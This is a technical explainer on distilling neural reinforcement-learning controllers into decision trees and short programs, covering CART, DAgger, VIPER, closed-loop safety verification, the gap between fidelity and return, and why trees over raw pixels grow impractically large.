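# Where distilling neural controllers into decision trees and programs breaks down

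## How a neural controller is turned into a tree or a program

A controller is a rule that takes the current state of a system, such as a robot, a vehicle or the paddle in a video game, and selects its next action. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives rewards for good outcomes, and adjusts the controller until the rewards are high. The controller is now usually a neural network, a formula with thousands to millions of adjustable numbers. Such networks can control systems very well, but nobody can read them, and it is hard to prove anything about them. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) that even checking whether a network ever picks a forbidden action in a given region of inputs is NP-hard. Exact methods can therefore need exponentially more time as the network grows.

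In distillation, engineers first train a neural network and then train a simpler model to imitate it. The simpler model is either a decision tree, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, or a short program. Engineers hope to read this copy, prove it safe, and run it in place of the network. This often works on small tasks. On larger ones, the copy tends to perform worse than the network or to grow until it is impractical to read or prove safe.

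### Cart-pole and the basic terms

The standard small task is cart-pole. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the controller must keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart along a track. The details here come from *Cart Pole*, the task's reference page in Gymnasium, a library of test tasks. The *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two *actions* are pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each episode starts with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed (200 in the older version). Every step earns a reward of 1.

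A *policy* is a rule that maps what a controller observes to the action it takes. Its *return* is the total reward it collects in one episode, which on cart-pole is the number of steps the episode lasts. The *horizon* is the number of control steps in an episode, or the number that a proof covers. In distillation, the trained neural policy is the *teacher*, and the tree or program made to imitate it is the *student*. *Fidelity* is the share of states in which the student picks the teacher's action.

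Cart-pole suits decision trees partly because its four numbers already form a *symbolic state*, a short list of meaningful quantities. A controller that works from camera images of the same cart receives thousands of pixels, none of which is meaningful by itself.

### How a tree acts and how CART grows it

A decision tree chooses an action by testing the state, starting at its top node. A test might check whether the pole's angular velocity is at most 0.1. The result selects the left or right branch, which leads either to another test or to a leaf containing the action. The smallest useful tree has three nodes (one test and two leaves). Each further test adds one leaf, so a tree of 31 nodes has 15 tests and 16 leaves.

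An *axis-aligned split* compares one variable with a constant. These splits cut the state space into boxes, one for each leaf, and the action is constant within each box. This makes the tree convenient for proof, since only the physics of the system remains to be analysed within a box. The same structure is the tree's main weakness, because boxes can only follow a slanted boundary between the teacher's actions as a staircase, and a closer fit needs more steps. An *oblique split* compares a weighted sum of several variables with a constant, so it can represent a slanted boundary with a single test. A *linear leaf* outputs a linear function of the state instead of a fixed action. Both make the tree more expressive but somewhat harder to read and verify.

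The usual way to grow a tree is CART, short for Classification and Regression Trees, an algorithm from 1984. It takes a table of examples, here states with the action the teacher chose in each. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a widely used machine-learning library, sets out the procedure. At each node CART tries every variable and every candidate threshold, and measures how mixed the actions are in the two groups that result. A common measure is the Gini impurity,

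H = Σ p_k (1 − p_k),

where p_k is the share of examples in the group that carry action k. A group with only one action scores 0, and an even mix of two actions scores 0.5. CART averages the impurity of the two groups, weighted by their size, and keeps the split with the lowest average.

Suppose the teacher pushed left in 50 of 100 recorded states and right in the other 50. Splitting on the sign of the pole's angle gives two groups of 50, each with 45 examples of one action and 5 of the other, and the impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.18. Splitting on the cart's position leaves both groups evenly mixed, so the impurity stays at 0.5. CART therefore splits on the angle, then repeats the procedure inside each group until the tree reaches a depth limit or a group becomes too small to divide.

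The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each step and never revises it. Finding the best tree overall is NP-complete, so practical algorithms use this greedy approach, which according to scikit-learn's documentation cannot guarantee the best tree. A well-known failure case is the exclusive-or pattern, where the right action depends on whether two variables have the same sign. No single split helps, since both halves remain evenly mixed, although three tests in the right arrangement solve the problem. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, built a small control task of this kind and compared trees with at most three levels of tests. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 an optimal one, a greedy imitation method scored 0.34, while an exact solver that maximised return directly found a tree that scored 1.00.

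Trees that have grown too large can be pruned. Cost-complexity pruning adds a penalty α for each leaf and looks for the subtree that minimises R(T) + α|T|, where R(T) is the tree's error on the examples and |T| is its number of leaves. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) prunes trees distilled from neural policies and measures the reward after each cut. Reward is the right measure because a branch that handles very few examples may still prevent a crash.

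### What a program looks like

A *programmatic policy* is a policy written in a small programming language, with branches and sometimes loops or memory. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for such programs on several tasks. For cart-pole their method found a rule which, put into everyday words, takes three lines:

```
if (sum of recent cart positions) - (latest pole angular velocity) > 0
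then push left
else push right
```

The program compares a combination of two quantities with zero and uses several past observations, neither of which an axis-aligned tree over the current state can do in one test. It is therefore shorter than most trees, and arguably easier to understand.

The drawback is a much larger space of candidate programs. Verma and colleagues narrowed it with a *sketch*, a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program and leaves parts of it open. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed a choice among several PID controllers, which are standard in engineering and react to the present error, its recent sum and its rate of change. The search had to find the constants and the conditions for switching between controllers. It listed program shapes similar to the current one, shorter ones first, and fitted the constants to bring the program's output close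 to the teacher's.

On the 200-step version of cart-pole, where an average return of 195 counts as solved, the best programs from this search averaged 183.15 and the neural teacher 197.53. When Verma and colleagues fitted the constants with another optimisation method, the programs' average dropped to 143.21. Both runs used the same language and task, so the forty-point difference came from the search alone.

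### The distillation loop

The most obvious method is to run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a tree to this data. The data contains only states that the teacher reaches, so a tree can fit it well and still choose badly in other states. For example, a good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole nearly upright, so the data has hardly any examples of a pole at ten degrees. The student will eventually make a small mistake, reach a state unlike any in its examples, and choose a bad action there, which takes it even further from the states it was trained on.

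*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if the student disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states the teacher visits, its extra loss over T steps can be as high as T²ε. One factor of T arises because the student can make a mistake at any step, and the other because one mistake can affect every step that follows. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of one in a thousand, the student makes on average only 0.2 mistakes per episode along the teacher's path, but the bound allows a loss of 40 steps.

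Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and nearly every method discussed here builds on it. With a tree as the student, it works as follows:

1. Run the teacher for some episodes and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the *tree* and record the states it reaches, including the ones it reaches by mistake.
4. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states, and label them with its answers.
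5. Add the new examples to all the old ones, fit a new tree to the whole collection, and return to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, test all the trees and keep the best.

A neural teacher is more convenient than a human one in step 4 because it can supply an action for any state, as often as needed, with very little computation. Step 6 matters because the theory guarantees a good policy somewhere in the sequence, but it may not be the last one. Ross and colleagues also allow the teacher to take some of the actions in step 3, so that poor early students do not fill the collection with irrelevant states, but they found that letting the student take all the actions after the first round often works best.

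With this loop, the bound on lost performance becomes roughly uTε, where ε is the disagreement that remains on the states the students themselves visit, and u is the most performance that a single wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can recover from any wrong action within five steps, the loss in the earlier example is about 1 step instead of 40. The bound is useful only when ε is small, and a small tree may be unable to reduce ε enough. The bound also assumes that the training loss is convex, which doesn't hold for decision trees, so for trees DAgger is a well-motivated heuristic.

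The loop makes a large difference in practice. Verma and colleagues used a version of it to search for their racing programs. When they removed the relabelling step, the search found no program within twelve hours that could finish the race on either of two tracks. The full method found one that lapped the easier track in about 62 seconds, compared with 54 for the neural teacher.

### VIPER: spending the tree on the states that matter

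DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike, but on cart-pole some matter much more than others. When the pole is upright and still, a push in the wrong direction does almost no harm, because the next push can undo it. When the pole leans at eleven degrees and is falling, the wrong push ends the episode. A small tree cannot match the teacher everywhere, so it should be accurate in the second kind of state even if it makes many mistakes in the first.

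Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built this idea into an algorithm named VIPER. It uses information that many teachers already contain. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on. The state value V(s) is the return to expect from following the teacher straight away, so for a good teacher it is the value of the best action. VIPER gives each state the weight

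w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum runs over all actions. The weight is the gap between the best action and the worst, in other words what is at stake in that state.

VIPER then runs the DAgger loop with one addition. Before each fit, it draws a new set of examples from the collection, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and runs an unchanged CART on that set. If the best and worst actions are worth 150 and 149 in one state, and 150 and 10 in another, the second state is drawn 140 times as often. CART counts examples, so the second state has more influence on the tree. If the teacher's training method does not produce action values, VIPER instead uses the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives to each action. This measures how strongly the teacher favors one action over another, which is not quite the same as how much reward a mistake would lose.

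The 2018 results supported the whole approach. On a variant of cart-pole in which the cart must also move to the right, a 3-node tree earned the full return of 200. On a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, a 31-node tree played perfectly. In the Atari game Pong, the return is the difference in points, and 21 is perfect. Bastani and colleagues looked for the smallest tree that reached a given return in this game, once with VIPER and once with plain DAgger.

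| Return in Atari Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Choosing the examples well made the tree 4 to 27 times smaller without changing the kind of tree or the algorithm that grew it. However, gaining the last point in the table, from 20 to 21, made the VIPER tree six times larger.

In the Pong result, the teacher played from the screen image, while the tree read a symbolic state that other software had already extracted from the image: the position and velocity of the ball, and the position and motion of the paddle. Later retellings can easily omit that the tree replaced only the teacher's decision-making.

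Researchers still use CART to distill policies into trees. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended VIPER to teams of agents, growing the agents' trees together so that each agent can allow for what the others are likely to do. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted CART trees to 100,000 recorded decisions from simulated drone teams and report a fidelity of 97.9%. At a depth of 15, each drone's tree has about 1,800 tests. The fidelity depends heavily on hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, and was 78.2% on the raw observations.

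### What closed-loop verification asks

A verifier can check a single decision, such as whether the policy ever chooses to go forward when an obstacle is straight ahead and the sensors are noisy. Marzari and colleagues distinguish this from the harder problem of checking behavior over many steps, because a policy can pass every local check and still eventually reach an unsafe state. *Closed-loop verification* addresses the harder problem by proving a property of the controller and the system it steers running together. It needs a set of possible starting states S₀, a model f that gives the next state for each state and action, a set of safe states, and a horizon n. The verifier tries to prove that the system stays in the safe set for all n steps from every state in S₀. One method tracks the *reachable set*, which contains all the states the closed loop can be in at a given step. It starts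 with S₀ and computes each next set as S_{i+1} = {f(s, π(s)) : s ∈ S_i}, where π is the policy. Computing this set exactly is often impractical, so verifiers usually compute an enclosure, a somewhat larger set that contains it. If the enclosure stays inside the safe set, the policy is safe for those n steps. If it doesn't, the policy may be unsafe, or the enclosure may be too loose.

A tree that plays well in tests can still fail. The toy Pong tree had a perfect return over 50 test games, but verification showed that it could still lose, because the paddle can oscillate and miss when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a node at the top, and then proved that it never loses. For cart-pole, they proved only that the pole stays up for the first 10 steps, under a linear approximation of the physics.

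Ten steps are far too few to check that a tree is safe. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) could not prove any of 21 VIPER trees safe for 200 steps on the standard cart-pole task, which Verma and colleagues and others had treated as a warm-up exercise. For 20 of the trees, they found actual episodes that fail within that time. Three of the trees had an average return of at least 490 out of 500 and passed a ten-step check. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, a flaw that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. The shallowest of these three has three levels of tests, so none of them is a three-node tree, and the famous 2018 tree probably owes its small size partly to the easier variant of the task and the shorter episode.

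### Three places where the limit can lie

When a student performs worse than its teacher, or needs thousands of nodes to match it, there are three possible causes. One is a *search limit*, which means that a good tree or program of the allowed size exists but training did not find it. Vos and Verwer give a clear example in a grid world of 144 squares, where the controller must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. With at most three levels of tests, VIPER scored 0.19 on their scale and the exact solver scored 0.68. VIPER had used part of its tree to copy the teacher in a region that the teacher often visits but the small tree never reaches. A better algorithm or more computing time can fix this kind of failure.

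A *representational limit* means that the chosen kind of tree or program needs too many parts, although another kind would not. The simplest example is a tree that approximates a slanted boundary with a staircase of axis-aligned splits. More search does not help in this case, so the student has to be replaced with a different kind, perhaps one with oblique splits, linear leaves or memory.

An *intrinsic limit* means that every good policy for the task is complex in any representation considered. It is by far the hardest of the three to establish, because a single undiscovered compact program would refute it. If it holds, the engineer has to accept a lower return, simplify the task, or keep the network and look for safety by other means.

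## Agreement, return and safety: how to tell that a distilled policy has failed

An engineer has to establish that a student is poor, and in what respect, before asking whether the search, the representation or the task is the cause. The three measures in use are fidelity, return relative to the teacher, and the number of steps proved safe. A tree can do well on one and badly on the others. Which measures matter depends on what the tree is for. If it will replace the network, its return and safety matter, and fidelity is only a diagnostic. If people will read it as an explanation of the network, or want a proof about the tree to hold for the network too, fidelity matters in its own right.

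### What each measure captures

Fidelity is the share of states on which the student agrees with the teacher, so it depends on which states are counted. Counting the states the teacher visits, the states the student visits, or a regular grid over the whole state space can give widely different figures. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) points out that plain imitation aims for agreement on the teacher's states and DAgger for agreement on the student's. A published fidelity is therefore hard to interpret unless the set of states is also reported. When actions are continuous, such as a motor torque, exact agreement almost never occurs, so researchers measure the size of the error instead. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the mean squared error of the torque, the return,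 and the share of episodes in which the tree maintained balance for 1,000 steps.

Dividing the tree's return by the teacher's is misleading when returns are negative. On Acrobot, a swing-up task that deducts one point per step, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* lists −86 for the tree and −84 for the network, which gives the worse policy a ratio of 102%. It is safer to report the difference, or to rescale returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 1. Reports should also give the spread across episodes alongside the mean. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the tree scored 1,815 ± 1,061 and the network 3,917 ± 401, so the tree was worse and much less predictable. A tree can also outscore its teacher. On LunarLander, where a spacecraft must touch down gently, the tree scored 233 and the network 149.

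The teacher's own return can also be ambiguous. Many networks output a probability for each action, and the engineer can either sample an action from those probabilities or always take the most probable one. The two versions may earn different returns. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* that either one can earn more, because the most probable action need not be the most valuable. A tree always gives the same action in the same state, so the fairest comparison is with a teacher that always takes its most probable action.

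The number of steps proved safe is the largest n for which a verifier has shown that no starting state in S₀ leads to an unsafe state within n steps. This number means little unless S₀ and the model of the system are also given. Return is an average over sampled episodes, so rare failures barely change it. The toy Pong tree played 50 perfect test games, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be almost 6%. Some of the cart-pole trees that König and colleagues examined could therefore earn nearly full return without being provably safe for 200 steps.

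### How mistakes add up to lost return

An exact formula links the student's mistakes to its return. Bastani and colleagues give it as a lemma, and the proof takes a few lines. Let V_t(s) and Q_t(s, a) be the teacher's state and action values, as VIPER uses them, counted from step t to the end of the episode. The *gap* is the price of the student's choice π(s_t):

gap_t = V_t(s_t) − Q_t(s_t, π(s_t)).

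By definition, Q_t(s_t, π(s_t)) is the reward r_t at this step plus the teacher's average value in the next state. On average, then,

gap_t = V_t(s_t) − r_t − V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}).

Now add up the gaps over all T steps. The value subtracted at one step returns with a plus sign at the next, so these terms cancel in pairs. V_T is 0 because the episode is over. What remains, again on average, is

gap_0 + gap_1 + … + gap_{T−1} = V_0(s_0) − (r_0 + … + r_{T−1}) = teacher's return − student's return.

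The loss in return exactly equals the sum of the gaps along the student's own path. If the teacher always gives the same action in the same state, the gap is zero wherever the student agrees with it. Where they disagree, the gap may be large, small or zero. It may also be negative if the student chooses a better action than the teacher, which is how a student can outperform its teacher. Fidelity counts each disagreement as one mistake, however much it changes the return.

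If a simulator can be reset to a state where the two policies disagree, an engineer can directly measure the gap in return between their chosen actions. The engineer runs the rest of the episode once from each action, following the teacher policy after the first step, and compares the returns.

### DAgger's bound, VIPER's bound and critical states

The student makes Tε mistakes on average, so replacing every gap in the identity with the largest possible gap, u, gives DAgger's bound of uTε. If the wrong action in even one reachable state loses all the reward left in the episode, u rises to about T, and the bound then grows with T², as it does for plain imitation.

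The quadratic growth for plain imitation can occur, so a better proof can't remove it. Ross and colleagues cite the example of a program that predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. A wrong prediction becomes the next input, so later predictions are also wrong until a second error cancels the first. With an error rate of one in a thousand on correct inputs, their formula gives about 18 mistakes in 200 steps. If every input were corrected, the program would make 0.2 mistakes on average.

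Bastani and colleagues call a state *critical* if failing to take the teacher's action there forfeits all later rewards. Their Theorem 2.2 weights each disagreement by w(s), VIPER's weight for that state, instead of by the single worst case u. Let ε_N be the lowest average weighted disagreement that any student of the allowed kind achieves on the states collected over N training rounds. With high probability, at least one student from those rounds loses at most Tε_N plus a remainder that hardly grows with T.

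Suppose an episode has 200 steps with a reward of 1 each, and the student disagrees in 1% of states, or twice per episode. If a critical state puts u at 200, DAgger's bound allows a loss of 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, which is twice the maximum return. If every disagreement falls in a state where a wrong action can lose 1 point, the weighted bound is 2. If one in ten instead falls in a state where a wrong action can lose 150 points, the weighted bound is about 32. The weighted bound is therefore useful exactly when the student is accurate in critical states.

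The theorem is more a motivation for VIPER than a guarantee for any tree it produces. It requires a number of rounds proportional to T² times the square of the largest weight. With 200 steps and weights up to 200, that is more than a billion rounds, ignoring constant factors. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds for Atari Pong.

### A policy that agrees more and earns less

Theorem 2.3 concerns a small task. A row of states runs from s₋ₖ on the left to sₖ on the right, and the controller starts in the middle, at s₀. With k = 9, the episode has 3(k + 1) = 30 steps. Reaching the right-hand end, s₉, gives a reward of 29.5. Stepping down from s₋₈, the second state from the left, leads to a state with a reward of 30. There are no other rewards, and stepping down anywhere else ends the episode.

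The teacher goes left eight times and then down, for a return of 30. The student is so simple that it can only go left at every step or right at every step.

| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions before the episode ends | 10 | 10 |
| Decisions that match the teacher's | 9 | 1 |
| Summed gaps | 30 | 0.5 |
| Return | 0 | 29.5 |

The always-left policy matches the teacher as far as s₋₈ and then goes past the exit, a mistake with a gap of 30. The always-right policy disagrees with the teacher nine times. Its first eight mistakes lose nothing, because there would still be time to turn round and collect the 30. The ninth, the step from s₈ to s₉, loses half a point. An engineer who chose by fidelity would pick the always-left policy, which earns nothing.

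This example supports using the exact gap, but not the weight that VIPER uses in practice. VIPER penalizes each disagreement as if the student had taken the *worst* available action, whichever action it actually took. Here the worst action is usually to step down in the wrong place, which ends the episode with no reward, so the weight is 30 in every state from s₋₈ to s₈. The always-right policy then gets a total penalty of 9 × 30 = 270 and the always-left policy gets 30, which ranks them in the wrong order, just as plain agreement does. The problem disappears when there are only two actions, as on cart-pole, because the worst action is the only alternative to the right one. In tasks with many actions, a disastrous action that no student would take can make harmless states look critical.

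Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, raise a similar objection in robotics. They define a state as critical if a *small* error in the expert's action there can turn success into failure, and they estimate this by training an adversary that nudges the robot's actions within a fixed limit. Across four simulated robot-arm tasks, plain imitation succeeded in an average of 48.5% of attempts. Weighting the examples by their measure raised this to 61.5%, while weighting by the difference between the best and the average action value gave 46.0%. The gain depended on where plain imitation went wrong. In cube stacking, its errors were largest in critical states, and weighting raised success from 68% to 91%. In peg insertion, it was already accurate in those states, and weighting changed almost nothing. The students were neural networks with continuous actions, so the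 size of the gain may not carry over to trees, but its dependence on where the errors fall probably does.

### What 97.9% means over 200 steps

Even at the 97.9% fidelity that Farooq and Iqbal report for their drone trees, a 200-step episode would contain an average of 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 disagreements. If these were independent, about 98.6% of episodes would contain at least one (1 − 0.979²⁰⁰).

Farooq and Iqbal asked whether a safety result for the trees also holds for the networks. In their general bound, the probability of an accident under the network is at most the probability under the tree plus Hε, the horizon times the error rate. Here Hε is 4.2, so the bound exceeds 1 and is, as they say themselves, vacuous. The tree's verified collision probability is 0.3%, and guaranteeing at most 1% for the network would require a fidelity of at least 99.9965%. The real risk is probably far lower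 than the bound allows, since only 7% of the disagreements occurred close to another drone.

A much tighter calculation is possible if the task is small enough to list every state. Garrido-Merchán distilled a network into an ordered list of logical rules for a puzzle with two rooms, a key and a locked door, which has 16,944 reachable states. Rewards were discounted by a factor γ = 0.99 per step. The general bound on the loss is then 2R_max ε/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest reward for a single step. For γ = 0.99 this is 20,000 R_max ε, so the bound allows a loss of up to 20 R_max even for a student with 99.9% fidelity. Garrido-Merchán instead solved for the exact value of every action and added up the actual loss from each disagreement. This version of the identity follows the teacher's path and uses the student's values, and is equally exact. The resulting certificate was tighter than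 the general bound by a median factor of about 13,700 and was informative in all fifteen runs. The method solves linear systems with one equation per state, so it can't be used for most of the tasks on which distillation works poorly.

### The power-grid study

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of fidelity and return diverging. The simulated grid has 14 substations and 20 lines. When a line nears its limit, the controller can reroute power by reconnecting equipment inside a substation, choosing from 219 such actions. The teacher was a network with two layers of 256 units, trained for 200,000 steps.

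Dmitruka and Freivalds built the distillation data only from states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and sampled three actions per state from the network's probabilities. They fitted a tree with 100 leaves and a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 larger trees. Then they ran every controller on 100 new episodes, each up to three weeks long in five-minute steps.

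| Controller | Nodes | Agreement with the network | Mean return | Episodes that lasted three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | – | 1,821 | 3 |
| Network | – | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree | 199 | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Forest | 190,628 | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The tree disagreed with its teacher in more than a fifth of the test states, but its return was 23% higher than the teacher's. The forest was almost a thousand times larger than the tree and agreed with the teacher less often, but its return was the same as the tree's.

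Dmitruka and Freivalds attribute the forest's low agreement to how they drew the labels. The same state could appear in the data with up to three different actions, and the forest may have mixed these together, while the small tree predicted the most common one. The tree's disagreements with the network also look mild. In 99.9% of test states the tree's action was among the network's three most probable, and two of the 219 actions dominated the network's choices. Over all 100 episodes the tree survived for 472,802 steps and the forest for 472,804. This suggests that the two act almost identically in the states they reach, and that most of the 15-point difference in agreement comes from states they rarely reach.

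Some or all of the students' 23% lead over the network may come from removing randomness, which doesn't require a tree. The network had not fully converged, and Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that it sometimes drew a poor action at random, whereas a tree never chooses at random. The study doesn't test this explanation by running the network with its most probable action every time.

The study includes no formal verification, so no steps were proved safe. In one episode that ran to the end, the tree briefly drove a line above 120% of its limit, which the simulator allows and which barely affects the return. The tree also explains the network poorly, because it relied mainly on how the substations were connected, while the network relied mainly on how heavily each line was loaded.

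### No safe threshold for fidelity

An earlier study had already found that a tree could match its network's return with about 80% agreement. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) distilled networks for two standard tasks into trees of different depths. For Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, they measured agreement by comparing the actions at each point on a 100 by 100 grid of the car's position and speed.

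The 80% figure would be a poor rule of thumb, because a grid includes many states that no competent controller ever enters, and a student can disagree with its teacher in all of them without losing any return. Dahlin and colleagues suspect that this affected their cart-pole results, where agreement and return showed no clear relation for some kinds of student. On Mountain Car, however, agreement predicted return better than their alternative measure, which compared the returns that teacher and student collect from a grid of starting states.

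High agreement can be just as misleading. In *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (2020), which distilled policies for simulated road vehicles, even the smallest trees averaged over 90% accuracy. The trees differed more clearly in how often they failed when driving, and mid-sized trees seemed to fail less often than the largest. Garrido-Merchán's rule lists followed the network closely on cart-pole, but they did not achieve a higher return than the trees from CART and VIPER in any of fifteen runs.

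### Which measure to take first

Return should come first. It is cheap to measure, and there is no point in spending hours on a proof for a tree that plays badly. A reasonable order is:

1. Run the teacher with its most probable action. If it normally draws actions at random, run it that way as well.
2. Run the student from the same starting states. Compare the means, the spread and the worst episodes.
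3. Measure fidelity on the states the student visits, and separately on those the teacher visits.
4. Take a sample of disagreements on the student's path and measure their gaps by resetting the simulator.
5. If the return is good enough, try to prove safety for the horizon the task needs, and record S₀ and the model along with the result.

The combination of return and fidelity narrows down the cause.

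| Return | Fidelity | Probable cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the teacher's | High on the student's states | A good copy | Go on to verification |
| Close to the teacher's or higher | Low on the student's states | Cheap disagreements, or a weak teacher | Verify the tree itself; don't use it to explain the network |
| Low | High on the teacher's states, low on the student's | The student drifts into states it never trained on | Collect its own states with the DAgger loop |
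| Low | High on both | A few mistakes in critical states | Weight the examples by their gaps, or add examples there |
| Low | Low on both | A tree that is too small or of the wrong kind, or a poor search | Try a larger tree, and a better search at the same size |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. One possible fault is one that Vos and Verwer found on the frozen lake, where VIPER had used leaves on a region the student never entered. An engineer can look for it by counting how many leaves the student uses in its own episodes. If many are unused, a tree of the same size could probably do better, and the search is the first thing to check.

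When the return is good but the proof fails, the verifier may have found a starting state from which the tree really does fail. That state shows where to repair the tree, as it did for toy Pong. If the verifier found no such state, the tree may still be safe, and a tighter enclosure or a smaller set of starting states may be enough to complete the proof.

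## Image input: why trees over pixels fail and what an object detector changes

A student with low return and low fidelity may have the wrong inputs rather than too few nodes. Wrong inputs are the usual problem when a controller works from images. An Atari controller typically receives the last four screens as 84 by 84 grids of grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers in total. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, applies the same small filters across the whole screen, so what it learns about a ball in one corner also holds in the others. An axis-aligned tree cannot reuse what it learns in this way, because each of its tests compares the brightness of one pixel at a fixed position with a constant.

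### How many tests it takes to find a ball

Suppose the screen is black except for a one-pixel ball, which is equally likely to be at any of the 7,056 positions. The controller must push left if the ball is in the left half and right otherwise. A tree that reads the ball's x-coordinate needs only one test, x ≤ 42.

A tree that reads pixels has to test whether particular pixels are white. Because there is only one ball, finding a white pixel locates it, but each test that fails rules out only one position. If every test fails, the tree can stop only when all the remaining positions lie in the same half. By then it must have tested every pixel in the other half, which has 84 × 42 = 3,528 pixels. Any tree that is always correct therefore has at least 3,528 tests, whatever algorithm produced it.

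A tree with only 15 tests, as many as in the tree that played toy Pong perfectly, does hardly better than guessing. Its best strategy is to check 15 pixels on the left and answer "right" if they are all dark, which is correct for 50.2% of ball positions. With 1,000 tests, this strategy is correct for 64.2%.

CART also has almost no basis for choosing which pixel to test. The Gini impurity starts at 0.5, and a split on any single pixel lowers it only to about 0.49993, while a split on the x-coordinate lowers it to 0. In 10,000 recorded screens, each pixel is white only 1.4 times on average, and about a quarter of the positions never occur, so the tree can only apply a default answer to them.

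A larger ball makes the task easier, since it covers several pixels. The left half of the screen fits 210 separate squares of 4 by 4 pixels, and the tree must test at least one pixel in each to rule out a ball of that size. For a ball of 8 by 8 pixels, the minimum falls to 50 tests, which is feasible for an ordinary tree. Trees over pixels are therefore weakest on small objects, such as the ball and missiles in many Atari games.

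Moving backgrounds have the opposite effect. Suppose a second white object, two pixels wide, drifts across the screen. When a tested pixel is white, the tree has to test the neighbouring pixels to identify the object and, if it isn't the ball, continue the search. Branches never rejoin, so the tree needs a separate copy of the remaining search under each pixel it tests. The longest path barely grows, but the total number of tests rises to 3,527 + 3,526 + … + 1, or about 6.2 million.

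Measuring the ball's velocity takes at least two frames. If the ball moves by up to 3 pixels along each axis between frames, it can be in any of 49 places in the second frame, and 21 of them are to the left of where it started. To detect leftward motion, a tree can locate the ball in the older frame and then check those 21 pixels in the newer one, but it needs a separate set of checks for each of the 7,056 starting positions.

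| Decision | Tests on pixels | Tests on object coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Which half a one-pixel ball is in | at least 3,528 | 1 |
| The same for a ball of 4 by 4 pixels | at least 210 | 1 |
| The same for a one-pixel ball and a moving decoy | about 6.2 million by the search above | 1 |
| Whether a one-pixel ball is moving left | about 155,000 by the search above | 1 on the difference between the two x-coordinates |

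Coordinates alone do not fully solve the last problem. If a tree reads the old and new x-coordinates but can only compare each with a constant, it has to trace the diagonal boundary between "moved left" and "did not move left" as a staircase. On a screen 84 pixels wide, this takes at least 166 tests. To avoid this, the engineer has to supply the difference between the two coordinates as an extra input or allow oblique splits.

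This is a representational limit, because a short counting argument rules out any small tree that tests one pixel at a time. An oblique split avoids the limit by combining many pixels in one test. It can find which half of the image the ball is in by adding up the brightness of all 3,528 pixels in the left half. However, a person would have to read thousands of weights to understand that test, and the sum cannot distinguish the ball from other white objects.

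### Experiments with trees on pixels

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2021) make the most direct comparison in *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded 50,000 steps from trained networks in each of three games and fitted trees to the networks' *action advantages* (each action's value minus the state's value). One set of trees took the colour images as input, with 49,152 numbers per frame. Another took the output of a network that had learned, without labels, to divide the picture into three objects and describe each with 16 numbers. They measured the fit by variance reduction, which is how much of the spread in the advantages the tree's splits remove. The table gives the number of leaves, with the variance reduction in brackets.

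| Game | CART on pixels | CART on object features | Look-ahead search on object features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 1,007 (0.085) | 204 (0.082) | 62 (0.085) |
| Space Invaders | 705 (0.050) | 375 (0.052) | 76 (0.054) |
| Assault | 642 (0.048) | 315 (0.057) | 83 (0.075) |

Switching from pixels to object features cut the CART trees to about a fifth of their size in Flappy Bird and about half in the other two games, with a similar or better fit. Trees from a version of VIPER adapted to predict advantages also shrank, from 453–653 leaves to 191–319. The last column replaces CART's greedy choice of splits with a search that tries many sequences of splits before choosing one. In Space Invaders and Assault, this search shrank the trees by a larger factor than the change of input did. Pixel trees may therefore be large partly because CART chooses splits greedily, but Liu and colleagues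 could not run the same search on pixels because it needed too much computation.

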